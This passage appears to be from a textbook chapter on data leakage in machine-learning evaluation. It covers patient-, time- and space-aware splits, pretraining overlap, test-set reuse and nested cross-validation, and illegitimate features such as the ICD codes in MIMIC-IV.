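Hou, He and colleagues (2026), in *MalariaNet*, used a popular set of 27,558 images of single blood cells, cut from about 200 microscope slides. Nearly all earlier work, and the first version of their own study, had split these images by cell, so cells from the same slide could appear in both the training and test sets. When they split by slide instead, the accuracy of their small network fell from 97.1% to 95.6%. That drop is within the variation between their three random seeds, although accuracy fell for all eight networks they tested. Leakage probably inflated accuracy much less here than for the brain scans because an infected person's slide also contains healthy cells, so a network can't label a cell correctly just by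 recognizing its slide.

The comparisons between designs changed far more. Four parts of the network each seemed to add 0.4 to 0.8 points of accuracy with the split by cell, but those gains were within the noise with the split by slide. A different final layer had seemed to add seven points on images from another laboratory, but its advantage shrank to 1.8 points, with a standard deviation of 5.5 between seeds. The small network had also appeared to match one a hundred times its size, but it was about one point behind with the split by slide.

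When the data were split by slide, each test set had thousands of cells but only 30 groups of slides, so it contained little independent evidence. Treating the cells as independent gave a margin of error of ±0.6 points. When Hou and colleagues resampled whole slides instead, the margin was ±1.2 points for two of the seeds and ±3.3 for the third.

### The dispute over splitting by person

Saeb and colleagues argued that any study aiming to diagnose new people should split its data by person. They trained a random forest on smartphone recordings of 30 people to identify six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs. When they shuffled the records before splitting, the error was about 2% regardless of the number of people. When they split by person, it was 27% with two people and 7% to 9% with all 30. They also simulated patients and compared each method's error estimate with the error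 on new simulated patients. Splitting by person gave the closer estimate, while shuffling gave one that was far too low.

*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) presents a disagreement between two of the paper's reviewers about how far to take this, along with the original team's reply. Max Little based his objection on a model in which each person is a cluster and each record is an independent draw from the mixture of clusters. Under that model, a random split gives training and test sets that are independent and have the same distribution, which is all that cross-validation assumes. A split by person puts different clusters on the two sides, so the distributions differ, and a trained model may do badly only because its training data lacked part of the pattern. Little supported this with Parkinson's data in which successive records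 from one person were almost uncorrelated, although people differed from one another.

Little's mathematics is sound, but a new draw from his mixture is another record from someone already in the study. Each new patient at a clinic is a new cluster, so the clinic will also face the mismatch he objects to. Saeb and colleagues replied that in a small study with shuffled records, an algorithm could diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length.

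Another of Little's points still holds despite this reply. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a model can learn to detect age, and splitting by person will not reveal this. Readers may trust the result more because the split was correct. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, agreed that changing the cross-validation can measure the effect of such a confound but cannot remove it. He also warned against holding out one person at a time, because a single person gives a poor measure of error, and recommended test sets of 10% to 20% of the data.

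Varoquaux thought that the intended use should settle the choice, and he expressed the difference in terms of expected loss. Let Z stand for the patient. The two quantities a study might want are

new patients: E_Z[ E[ L(Y, f(X)) | Z ] ], with Z drawn afresh from the population

a known patient z: E[ L(Y, f(X)) | Z = z ]

If a model will be used on new patients, all of a patient's records belong on the same side of the split. If it will be used on known patients, whose history it will have, each patient should appear on both sides, with the later records in the test set.

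### Time

Shuffling the records of known patients would also be wrong, as Saeb and colleagues pointed out, because the model would learn a patient's state in March partly from the records for April. Shuffling causes the same problem in any forecasting study. Suppose a quantity moves up or down by a random step each day, with standard deviation σ. After shuffling, most test days have both the day before and the day after in the training set, so a flexible model with the date among its inputs can guess the midpoint, with a typical error of 0.7σ. A real forecast has an error of σ for tomorrow and √30 σ, or about 5.5σ, for 30 days ahead. A study that claims to forecast a month ahead but shuffles its days can therefore report an error several times too small.

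Walk-forward testing avoids putting the same period on both sides by repeating what a forecaster would have done at the time. The program trains on 2015 to 2018 and tests on 2019, then trains on 2015 to 2019 and tests on 2020, and so on to the end of the data. If old data are no longer useful, the training window can drop its earliest year at each step. Reporting the score for each year as well as the average is useful because a steady decline suggests that the patterns are changing.

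When labels take time to arrive, the training data has to end earlier. In the running example, the outcome is whether a patient develops high blood pressure within a year. For a patient seen in December 2018, nobody knows the label until December 2019, so a model built on January 1, 2019 could only have learned from patients seen before January 2018. The training data for the 2019 test should stop there, leaving a one-year gap between the training and test data.

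Scikit-learn's `TimeSeriesSplit` produces walk-forward folds and can leave a gap between the training and test data. It relies on row order, so programs have to sort the data by time first. It also counts the gap in rows. If the number of visits varies from month to month, cutting the data at explicit dates is safer.

### Space

Nearby places tend to resemble each other, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) studied its effect on maps of forest biomass, the weight of living vegetation per hectare. They combined inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries into about 60,000 one-kilometer squares, then trained a random forest to predict each square's biomass from 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables.

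Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation gave an R² of 0.53, so the model explained about half of the variation between squares. Ploton and colleagues then used a blocked split, which divides the map into areas and holds out whole areas at a time. With 44 blocks, R² fell to 0.14 and the typical error rose from 56.5 to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Predicting the average for every square would have given an error of 82.

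A square at the edge of one block still has close neighbors in the next, so Ploton and colleagues also used a buffered split, testing one square at a time and deleting all the training squares within a chosen distance. R² was 0.50 with no buffer, about 0.15 with a buffer of 50 kilometers, and practically zero beyond 100 kilometers. A model that received only the coordinates of each square performed about as well as the full model. The satellite and climate variables could also predict a square's location to within about 25 kilometers. The full model had apparently learned to identify locations, much as the MRI networks had learned to identify individual brains.

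Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, objected that a map's accuracy is an average over all its squares, including the many close to a survey point. A test that removes every nearby point measures performance only on the squares far from survey points, which are harder to predict. They checked this on a region of the Amazon basin, treating an existing biomass map as the truth. They drew 500 training points, trained a random forest, and compared its true error over the whole region with each validation method's estimate. They repeated this 500 times for each way of choosing the points.

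Ordinary cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the points were spread evenly or at random, but too optimistic when they were clustered. The blocked and buffered methods were too pessimistic in every case, and the buffered method severely so. Its buffer had a radius of 350 kilometers, and a circle of that size covers a quarter of the study region.

Wadoux and colleagues recommend collecting a separate test sample by choosing locations at random from the whole map, with known probabilities. This gives an unbiased estimate of the map's accuracy, no matter how similar neighboring places are. Such a sample requires extra fieldwork, and many maps rely on old surveys that weren't designed for this. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) defends spatial cross-validation when a random sample is impractical.

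Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, reproduced the Amazon simulation and added cases between evenly spread points and a completely new region. They argue that most real maps fall between these extremes. Their preferred method measures how far each square of the map is from its nearest training point and builds folds whose test points lie at similar distances from their own training points. *Soil carbon in the world's tidal marshes* uses this method because its map covers the whole world but most of its samples come from the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom.

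On this view, the R² of 0.53 for central Africa is a fair estimate for squares next to surveyed forest, and the near-zero score applies to squares more than 100 kilometers away. The accuracy of the whole map depends on how many squares lie at each distance.

### Copying the intended use

Both disputes are compatible with a common rule that the split should copy the situation in which someone will use the model. Saeb and colleagues put this in their title, and Linnenbrink and colleagues say the split should reflect the prediction situation. Wadoux and colleagues' random sample of the mapped area follows the rule exactly, since it draws from the same squares that map users will look up. Little found the idea appealing but warned against applying it uncritically, because of confounds such as age.

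| What the study claims the model can do | What the test set should contain |
|---|---|
| Diagnose people it has never seen | All the records of some patients |
| Predict the future of a known patient | The latest records of each patient |
| Work in other hospitals | All the patients of some hospitals |
| Forecast next year's cases | The latest period, after a gap if labels arrive late |
| Fill in a map between survey points | A random sample of the map, or folds with matched distances |
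| Map a region that nobody has surveyed | Whole blocks far from the training data |

A study can make more than one of these claims. A model that will predict next year's cases among new patients needs test records that are later than the training data and come from different people. Little suggested running both the shuffled split and the split by person and comparing the results. A large difference may mean the model is using people's identities, and the team can then look for the reason.

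### Overlap with a pretrained model's training data

Many teams start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large collection of data, and adapt it to their task. Even if a team splits its own data correctly, it may test on images that the pretrained model has seen. Pretraining does not cause this problem when the pretraining data is unrelated to the team's own. For example, some of the networks in the malaria study had first learned from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs.

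Some pathology models answer questions about whole-slide images, which are very large scans of tissue samples. Their training data and test questions often both come from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive. Its identifiers record the contributing hospital, the patient and the slide, so anyone can count how many of each appear in both sets.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, checked eight training collections and four test sets for shared patients. One collection, WSI-Bench, included 92.3% of the patients in a popular test set, SlideBench, and all the patients in another, WSI-VQA. WSI-Bench's own training and test sets shared 83.1% of their patients. WSI-VQA's own split kept patients apart, but every hospital in its test set also appeared in its training set.

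Having the same hospital on both sides of a split matters because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on slide features from two pretrained image models, and it identified the hospital with AUCs of 0.955 and 0.980. If one hospital's slides were mostly of one cancer, a model could use stain color as a clue to the diagnosis.

The evidence on how much this overlap raises scores is weaker. Zhang and colleagues ran one published model, WSI-LLaVA, on SlideBench and compared patients who were in its training data with patients who were not. In four subsets of the questions, accuracy was three to eight percentage points higher for the patients in the training data. The largest gap, on questions about microscopic detail, was 71.8% against 64.3%, but the second figure rests on 14 questions, and one more correct answer would have raised it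 to 71.4%. The subsets also overlap, so the four gaps are weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be.

Comparing published models on SlideBench cannot isolate the effect of leakage, because the models differ in many other ways. WSI-LLaVA had 82.5% accuracy with 92.3% patient overlap, SlideChat had 81.2% accuracy with no patient overlap, and PathGen-LLaVA had only 46.5% accuracy with 94.3% overlap.

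The audit covers only the stage at which developers train a model to answer questions. Before that, the part of the model that processes images has learned from a separate collection, which developers often do not disclose. Similar overlap could affect GraphCodeBERT, the most robust model on SecretBench, because it had already learned from 2.3 million functions in public code, some of which could come from the benchmark's files.

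Developers can remove known patients from the training data. One of the audited collections shared no patients with any of the four test sets, but still shared about a tenth of the hospitals with three of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing on tissue from hospitals that contributed to none of the major training collections, and reporting the patient and hospital overlap next to every score. If developers keep the training data secret, a team can test on samples collected after the pretrained model's release, since the model cannot have trained on them.

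## What happens when the test data help choose the model?

A team can split its data correctly, fit every preparation step on the training rows alone, and still report an inflated score. This happens when it compares several models on the test set and publishes the best result, which is partly due to luck.

### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose a team has 100 test cases and ten models, each of which would be right on 80% of new cases. Chance moves each model's test score away from 80%, with a standard deviation of

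s = √( p(1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 ) = 0.04

or four points. If the models make their mistakes independently, the score of model i is roughly p + s·Z_i, where Z_i is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The best of K scores is then p plus s times the largest of K draws, and on average it comes to

E[best score] = p + s · m_K, where m_K = ∫ x · K φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The density of the largest draw is K φ(x) Φ(x)^(K−1), because one of the K draws has to equal x and the other K − 1 have to fall below it. For ten models m_K is about 1.54, so the highest test accuracy among them is about 86% on average, although the model that achieves it will be right on only 80% of new cases.

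| Models tried | m_K | Best score with 100 test cases | Best score with 1,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 82.3% | 80.7% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 87.5% | 82.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90.0% | 83.2% |

The real excess is usually smaller, because models tested on the same cases tend to fail on the same ones. If the test set happens to contain many easy patients, all ten scores rise together, which gives no model an advantage over the others. If each pair of scores has correlation ρ, the excess shrinks to s · m_K · √(1 − ρ).

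Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how similar 66 image classifiers were on ImageNet. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with about 62% if their mistakes had been independent. For models of equal accuracy, that implies a correlation of about (0.85 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.6, which would cut the excess in the example from 6.2 points to 3.9. Ten versions of one model with slightly different settings would probably be more alike. The excess is also smaller when the models differ in quality, because the winner then scores highest partly because it is better.

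### Where it happens in code

In the simplest case, a study has no final test set. The team splits its data into a training set and a validation set, tries 50 settings, and reports the best validation score as if it were a test score.

Cross-validation can hide the same mistake. Scikit-learn's `GridSearchCV` runs a cross-validation for every combination of settings and stores the highest average as `best_score_`. That number is the maximum of many noisy averages, and if a paper reports it as the test result, the test folds were also used for tuning. The mistake is harder to spot when a "preliminary study" uses all the data to find good settings, which are then held fixed during cross-validation. The cross-validation script contains no search, so a reader who checks only that script will find nothing wrong.

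Neural networks add another route. Training proceeds in epochs, or passes through the training data, and the code often checks the score after each one:

```python
# Wrong: the test set decides which epoch counts
best = 0
for epoch in range(100):
    train_one_epoch(model, train_rows)
    best = max(best, accuracy(model, test_rows))
print("Test accuracy:", best)
```

The program prints the largest of 100 scores. The scores are strongly correlated because the network changes little from one epoch to the next, but the largest is still biased upward. Choosing the epoch on validation rows and computing the test accuracy once, after the loop, fixes this.

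Some selection never appears in the code. A team may run five algorithms and report only the one that did best on the test set, pick the best random seed, or report the AUC because the accuracy was disappointing. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) also covers decisions made during the analysis, such as adding a feature to fix errors seen on the test set.

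### Tuning on noise

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured how tuning alone affects the error estimate. They generated at least 1,000 datasets with no signal, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random features. On each dataset, they computed a classifier's cross-validated error at many settings and kept the lowest, then measured the tuned classifier's true error on 20,000 new samples.

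One classifier, shrunken centroids, pulls the average profiles of both classes toward the overall mean, then assigns each sample to the class with the nearer average. Its one setting is the strength of the pull. The other classifier was a support vector machine with two settings and three features, which the program selected again inside each fold.

| Classifier | Lowest cross-validated error, on average | True error | Datasets where the estimate was more than 20 points too low |
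|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 22.2% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% | 25.3% |

This bias is much milder than in the textbook example of selecting features on all the rows, which gave a 3% error, because only one or two numbers carried information out of the test folds. On an unlucky dataset, it can still make a model that does no better than chance look good enough to publish.

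Varma and Simon explain why the bias appears with any kind of resampling. Suppose K settings are equally good and each setting's error estimate is as likely to fall below the true error as above it. If the estimates are independent, the lowest one falls below the true error with probability 1 − (1/2)^K, which is 99.9% for ten settings.

They chose these classifiers because of two published papers. Hastie, Tibshirani and colleagues, who introduced shrunken centroids, had chosen the amount of shrinkage by looking at the cross-validated error and the test error together. Peng and colleagues had tuned a support vector machine and reported only its lowest cross-validated error, with no independent test.

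### Bias that reorders classifiers

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found that selection inflates some methods' scores more than others, so it can distort comparisons between methods. They used three closely related classifiers and 13 public benchmark datasets, most of them with 100 ready-made splits into training and test rows. When they tuned each classifier separately on the training rows of every split, they found no statistically significant difference between the three.

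Many papers on these benchmarks had used a shortcut to save computing time. They tuned on only the first five splits, then used the median of the five values for each setting on all 100 splits. Because the splits reuse the same rows, some of the rows that guided the tuning later appear as test rows. When Cawley and Talbot applied the shortcut to kernel ridge regression, one of the classifiers, its error fell on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. The largest drop was on a heart disease dataset, from 16.7% to 15.7%. Kernel ridge regression now looked significantly better than the other two classifiers, which were scored without the shortcut.

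Using the shortcut for every classifier would not make the comparison fair. On the heart data, it lowered the error of kernel ridge regression by 1.0 points but that of a Gaussian process classifier by only 0.3. In a further experiment, Cawley and Talbot found that the shortcut helped most when the tuning score was noisiest, so it favored the least reliable way of tuning.

Reused rows caused only part of the drop in error. The shortcut still lowered the error in a simulation where every split had entirely new data, because the median of five searches gives steadier settings than one search. Anyone applying the method to a new dataset would run only one search and get the higher error.

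Cawley and Talbot also tested tuning in a preliminary study, where they chose the settings once using all the data and then ran ten-fold cross-validation with those settings fixed. The estimated error was too low on all 13 benchmarks, and significantly so on 11, although there were only two settings to tune. On a breast cancer dataset, the estimate was 1.2 points too low, while the best and worst of the three classifiers differed by only 0.2 points when tuned without the test data.

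Tuning on a noisy score can also produce a worse model. Cawley and Talbot compared a simple version of kernel ridge regression, which has one scale for all the features, with a flexible version that has a separate scale for each. The flexible version can imitate the simple one by setting all its scales equal, so in principle it should always do at least as well. On the heart data, which has 13 features, it lowered the quantity that tuning minimizes from 42.6 to 37.0, but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%. With so many scales to adjust, the search had fitted the peculiarities of a small sample. The flexible version was significantly better on only one of the 13 benchmarks.

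### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation keeps the whole search inside each training portion. Suppose a team wants to tune a support vector machine over ten values of each of its two settings, or 100 combinations, with five outer and five inner folds. The procedure is:

1. Divide the rows into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining rows into five inner folds.
3. For each of the 100 combinations, train on four inner folds and score the fifth, until every inner fold has had its turn. Average the five scores.
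4. Take the combination with the best average and train it on all the rows outside the outer fold.
5. Score that model on the outer fold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds and average the five outer scores.

In scikit-learn the search object can go into the outer cross-validation like any other model:

```python
search = GridSearchCV(SVC(), {"C": C_values, "gamma": gamma_values}, cv=5)

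# Wrong as a test score: the highest of 100 averages
search.fit(X, y)
print(search.best_score_)

# Right: each outer fold runs its own search on its training rows
print(cross_val_score(search, X, y, cv=5).mean())
```

The search still needs the pipelines and patient-level folds of the earlier sections, in the inner split as well as the outer.

The procedure takes 5 × (5 × 100 + 1) = 2,505 model fits. As with feature selection inside the folds, the score measures the whole procedure, so the team has to run the search once more on all the rows to get a model it can use, which adds 501 fits. The total is 3,006 fits, six times as many as in an ordinary search. At two minutes a fit, that takes 100 hours instead of 17.

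On Varma and Simon's noise data, nested cross-validation estimated the error of shrunken centroids at 54.2%, against a true 50%. When they gave ten of the 6,000 features a real difference between the classes, it estimated the support vector machine's error at 35.3%, against a true 32.0%. They attribute these small overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40 in the outer folds. That may explain the result on the data with a signal, but on pure noise an extra training sample can't lower the error. A likelier cause there is that, with two classes of 20, holding out one sample always leaves its class smaller in the training set, which biases the classifier against that class.

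### Is it necessary for choosing a classifier?

Researchers can use cross-validation to choose a model or to assess one. The statistician Mervyn Stone was the first to separate the two uses clearly, according to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*. The case for nested cross-validation is strongest for assessment. Wainer and Cawley (2018) argue in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* that researchers who only need to choose a model can usually skip it.

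They reason that inflated scores do not harm the choice if every candidate's score is inflated by about the same amount. They tested this with 12 classification algorithms on 115 two-class datasets. Six times per dataset, they used a random half of the rows to choose one algorithm by nested cross-validation and one by the ordinary kind, which they call "flat". They then measured the accuracy of both choices on the other half.

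The two methods picked the same algorithm 62% of the time, compared with 8% for random picks. When the candidates were only the three strongest algorithms on average (random forests, support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel and gradient boosting), they agreed 71% of the time. With the same three candidates, they agreed 80% of the time on the 32 datasets with at least 2,000 rows. When the choices differed, the accuracy lost was usually smaller than the error of the nested estimate, which Wainer and Cawley consider irrelevant in practice.

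They limit the claim in two ways. First, all 12 algorithms had only one to three settings to tune. With many more, as in a neural network or the flexible kernel with a scale for each feature, the flat score could favor the method that overfits most. Second, the claim covers only a practitioner's choice of the top algorithm. A scientist who wants to show that one algorithm beats another cannot rely on flat scores, because the full rankings differed between flat and nested scores. Gradient boosting, which had one more setting than its two main rivals, ranked first by the flat scores and third by the nested ones.

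A team needs an outer cross-validation loop or an untouched test set to get an unbiased score for the model it chose. Nested cross-validation can still give an inflated score if a team runs it separately for 12 algorithms and publishes the highest result, because that result is the best of several noisy scores. To avoid this, the team has to include the choice of algorithm in the inner search along with the settings.

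### When a whole field shares one test set

Even if each team follows the rules and uses a public test set only once per paper, later teams build on whatever scored well before, so their models are no longer independent of the test set. Mania and colleagues give the worst-case error of the estimates for K models and n test cases. It grows like √(log K / n) if the models are fixed in advance, but can grow much faster, like √(K / n), if each new model can depend on the earlier scores.

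Dwork and colleagues show that even limited use of held-out data in building a model can inflate its measured accuracy. Their simulated analyst has 10,000 training rows, 10,000 held-out rows, and 10,000 random features unrelated to the labels. She keeps a feature only if its correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets and exceeds 0.01 in absolute value in each. She then builds a classifier that adds up 500 of the surviving features, each with the appropriate sign. Its accuracy is over 63% on both the training and held-out rows, but 50% on new data.

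The approximation given earlier for hand-picked noise explains the figure. About 5% of the features, or 500, pass the check by luck, with an average held-out correlation of about 0.015, and Φ(0.015 × √500) is about 63%. Using the held-out rows to guard against chance findings made them useless for measuring the result.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which checks the analyst's models against the held-out rows without giving the analyst direct access to them. The analyst can use the training set freely. If a model's training score and held-out score are close, the algorithm returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more scores. The number of checks allowed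 can grow exponentially with the number of held-out rows, provided that few of the models are overfitted.

In the simulation, Thresholdout estimated the accuracy correctly to within its threshold of four points. That is too coarse for a field where competing results can differ by half a point, and the mathematical guarantee requires stricter parameters than the experiment used. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt proposed a simpler rule for competitions, under which participants learn a new score only when they beat their previous best. Kaggle, the largest competition platform, instead splits its test set into a public part, on which participants see their scores throughout, and a private part, which decides the final ranking.

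### How much damage reuse has done

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) used Kaggle's split between public and private test data as a natural experiment, since a model that had adapted to the public part should do worse on the private part. Across 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, it found little sign of this. Even among the top 10% of submissions, where adaptation should be strongest, the gap in accuracy was typically under one percentage point. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

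The exceptions had tiny test sets or rows that depended on each other. One competition had 90 rows in its public test set, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, asked the same question about two of the most heavily reused test sets in the field. One was ImageNet's, officially a validation set, although most papers report their results on it. The other belonged to CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Recht and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, drawing on the same image sources and giving the labelers the same instructions. They then ran dozens of published models on them. Here are five of the 66 ImageNet models:

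| Model | Accuracy, original set | Accuracy, new set | Rank, original set | Rank, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model lost accuracy, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues split such a loss into three parts: chance in drawing the new images, a difference in difficulty between the two sets, and adaptation to the old set. With 10,000 new images, chance could explain only about one point. The newest models lost least, but they should have lost most if adaptation were the main cause, since they came after years of tuning on the same images. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

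There is direct evidence that the new and original test sets differ in difficulty. Recht and colleagues recorded what share of human labelers had picked each photograph as an example of its class, and they assembled three versions of the new set. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set for the version matched to ImageNet on this measure, and 2.1 points higher for the version containing only the photographs that labelers picked most often.

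Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching was flawed because it also involved selection on a noisy score. Only about ten people had judged each photograph. The new candidates were on average less clear than the images already in ImageNet, so a candidate's high score was more likely to be due to chance. When 40 people judged each image, the average share was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for this left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the drop unexplained.

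That remainder is roughly the most that reuse could have added to ImageNet scores, and other differences between the two sets may account for some of it. Stable rankings do not rule out inflated scores because, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Their result is good evidence that the progress on ImageNet was real, but weaker evidence that any particular score was accurate.

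It is also weak evidence about small studies. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so s is about 0.2 points, and the best of 1,000 equally good models would gain only about 0.6 points by chance. Mania and colleagues calculate that researchers could test about 257,000 models on it, if they fixed them all in advance, and still expect every score to be within a point of the model's true accuracy. In a hospital study with 100 test patients, s would be much larger, and so would the chance gain from picking the best model.

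Rankings are also less reliable when some competitors choose from more models than others. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots using people's votes between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could privately test several variants of a model there and publish only the best one. In its simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, and a weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one that had entered only once.

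## When does an input give away the answer?

Even if a team splits its data correctly and leaves the test set alone until the end, its score will be wrong if one of the columns contains the answer. Such a column is called an illegitimate feature. To find one, a researcher can check whether each column's value would exist, unchanged by the outcome, when the prediction is needed.

Asking whether a value would exist at prediction time rules out anything filled in later, such as a cause of death. Asking whether the outcome changed the value rules out those that are available in time but exist only because somebody already knew or suspected the answer. The second question needs a slightly different reading for diagnosis, because the disease is already present and is supposed to affect the inputs. A tumor may show on a photograph of the skin, but a surgeon's pen mark next to it should not, because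 the surgeon drew it after deciding that the spot was suspicious.

In the running example, where a team forecasts who will develop high blood pressure within a year, the question sorts the columns like this:

| Column | Exists on the prediction date? | Could the outcome have shaped it? | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | No | Yes |
| Last year's blood pressure, in the normal range | Yes | No | Yes |
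| Prescription for a blood-pressure drug | Yes | Yes, doctors prescribe it for the condition | No |
| Diagnosis code from a visit six months later | No | Yes | No |
| Patient number | Yes | Yes, if the team numbered cases and healthy people separately | Only if the numbers are arbitrary |

Illegitimate features are proxies for the label, values recorded after the outcome, or traces of the data collection process.

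### Proxies for the label

In some datasets, a formula computes the label from the inputs. Two public datasets on autism screening contain answers to ten questions, a total score, a few facts such as age and sex, and a label for autistic traits. Several studies have reported accuracies above 95% on them. *Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) compared the scores with the labels. Among 1,054 toddlers, the label was positive exactly when the score was above 3. Among 6,075 older children and adults, everyone with a positive label scored at least 6, but 1,076 people with such scores had a negative label.

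Ben Ammar and Karamti merged the two datasets and trained models on three sets of columns. The best AUC was 1.000 with every column, 0.946 without the total score, and 0.766 without the score or the ten answers. The two higher figures show only that a program can learn to add up ten answers and apply a cutoff. The data contain no clinical diagnoses, so the figures are little evidence that the models can recognize autism. If the labels had come from clinicians' examinations, the ten answers would be ordinary inputs, because a parent can give them before anyone makes a diagnosis. Proxies for the outcome also undermined one of the civil-war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan rechecked.

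### Values recorded after the outcome

Hospitals describe each stay with ICD codes, a standard list of diagnoses used for billing, and staff finalize the codes after the patient has left. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions from the public MIMIC-IV database. The AUCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used much of the rest of the patient record.

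The most influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. If a patient arrives with stomach pain and dies of septic shock a week later, only the stomach pain is on record on the first day. Other codes gave the answer away less obviously. One model put some weight on a superficial injury to the cornea, perhaps because doctors have time to record minor injuries when a patient is stable. The database's documentation warns that the codes are added after discharge, yet 37 of 92 studies that used MIMIC data to predict an outcome of the same hospital stay used them as inputs.

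Models that predict court decisions can have the same problem when their input text reveals the ruling. Medvedeva and colleagues (2023) found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers on such models, more affected papers than any other review on the list that Kapoor and Narayanan keep at Princeton. The list gives the pitfalls as illegitimate features, temporal leakage and dependence between training and test cases. It doesn't count the papers with each pitfall, so it doesn't show how many used text that revealed the ruling.

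Researchers can easily use text written after the outcome by accident. A team predicting court rulings needs thousands of cases in digital form, and courts commonly publish the judgment, which judges and their clerks write once they know the result. Deleting the paragraph that announces the ruling doesn't remove the leak, because the legal reasoning argues toward the ruling, and the people who summarized the facts knew how the case ended when they chose what to include. The summary might dwell on the size of the cell and the months without medical care if the court upheld a prisoner's complaint, but on missed deadlines if it rejected the complaint.

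A model that learns these patterns is classifying finished documents by their outcome, even if the paper calls it prediction. That could help an archive label old judgments, but not a lawyer deciding whether to sue, who has no judgment to give the model. A forecast has to use documents that existed before the ruling, such as the complaint, the parties' written arguments and a lower court's decision.

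### Traces of how somebody collected the data

Suppose a team gets most of its positive cases from one source and most of its negative cases from another, then numbers the patients from the first source before those from the second. As *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out, a model can learn that patients with low numbers are more likely to be positive. The number is available at prediction time, but in this dataset it depends partly on the outcome. A scanner can give away the outcome in the same way if most of the positive images come from one hospital, as stain color could in the pathology slides.

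Ben Ammar and Karamti found that their demographic columns can reveal which of the two merged datasets a record came from. The age group "toddler" occurs in only one of them, where 69% of records are positive, compared with about 30% in the other. Guessing from the dataset alone would give an AUC of about 0.61, so part of the 0.766 AUC comes from merging the datasets.

The choice of time window can also give away the label. A team studying sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may use each septic patient's data from admission until the sepsis begins, but everyone else's data from the whole stay. Events that happen shortly before discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, then appear mostly in the records of patients without sepsis. Time since admission is also related to the label. Making every patient's prediction at the same point, say 24 hours after admission, removes the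 difference.

### The hypertension model

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, used health records covering almost 95% of Maine's population. They excluded anyone with a recorded diagnosis of hypertension before the year they were predicting. They trained a model on the 2013 records of 823,627 people, 92,512 of whom were first diagnosed in 2014, and tested it on the 2014 records of 680,810 people, predicting diagnoses in 2015. Its AUC was 0.870, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for earlier models, and the paper reports that the model was already in use in Maine.

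In 2021, three critics wrote to the journal about the model's ranking of its inputs. Five of the six most important were drugs for high blood pressure (lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan). The critics suspected that the model was finding people who already had hypertension but whose records didn't yet contain the diagnosis. A doctor might prescribe lisinopril in 2014 and enter the diagnosis code in 2015. The data would then count the patient as a new case, even though the prescription had already revealed the condition.

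Checking dates would not reveal the problem with these inputs, because the prescriptions came before the year being predicted. Testing on a later year than the training data would not reveal it either if doctors were as slow to record diagnoses in 2014 as in 2013.

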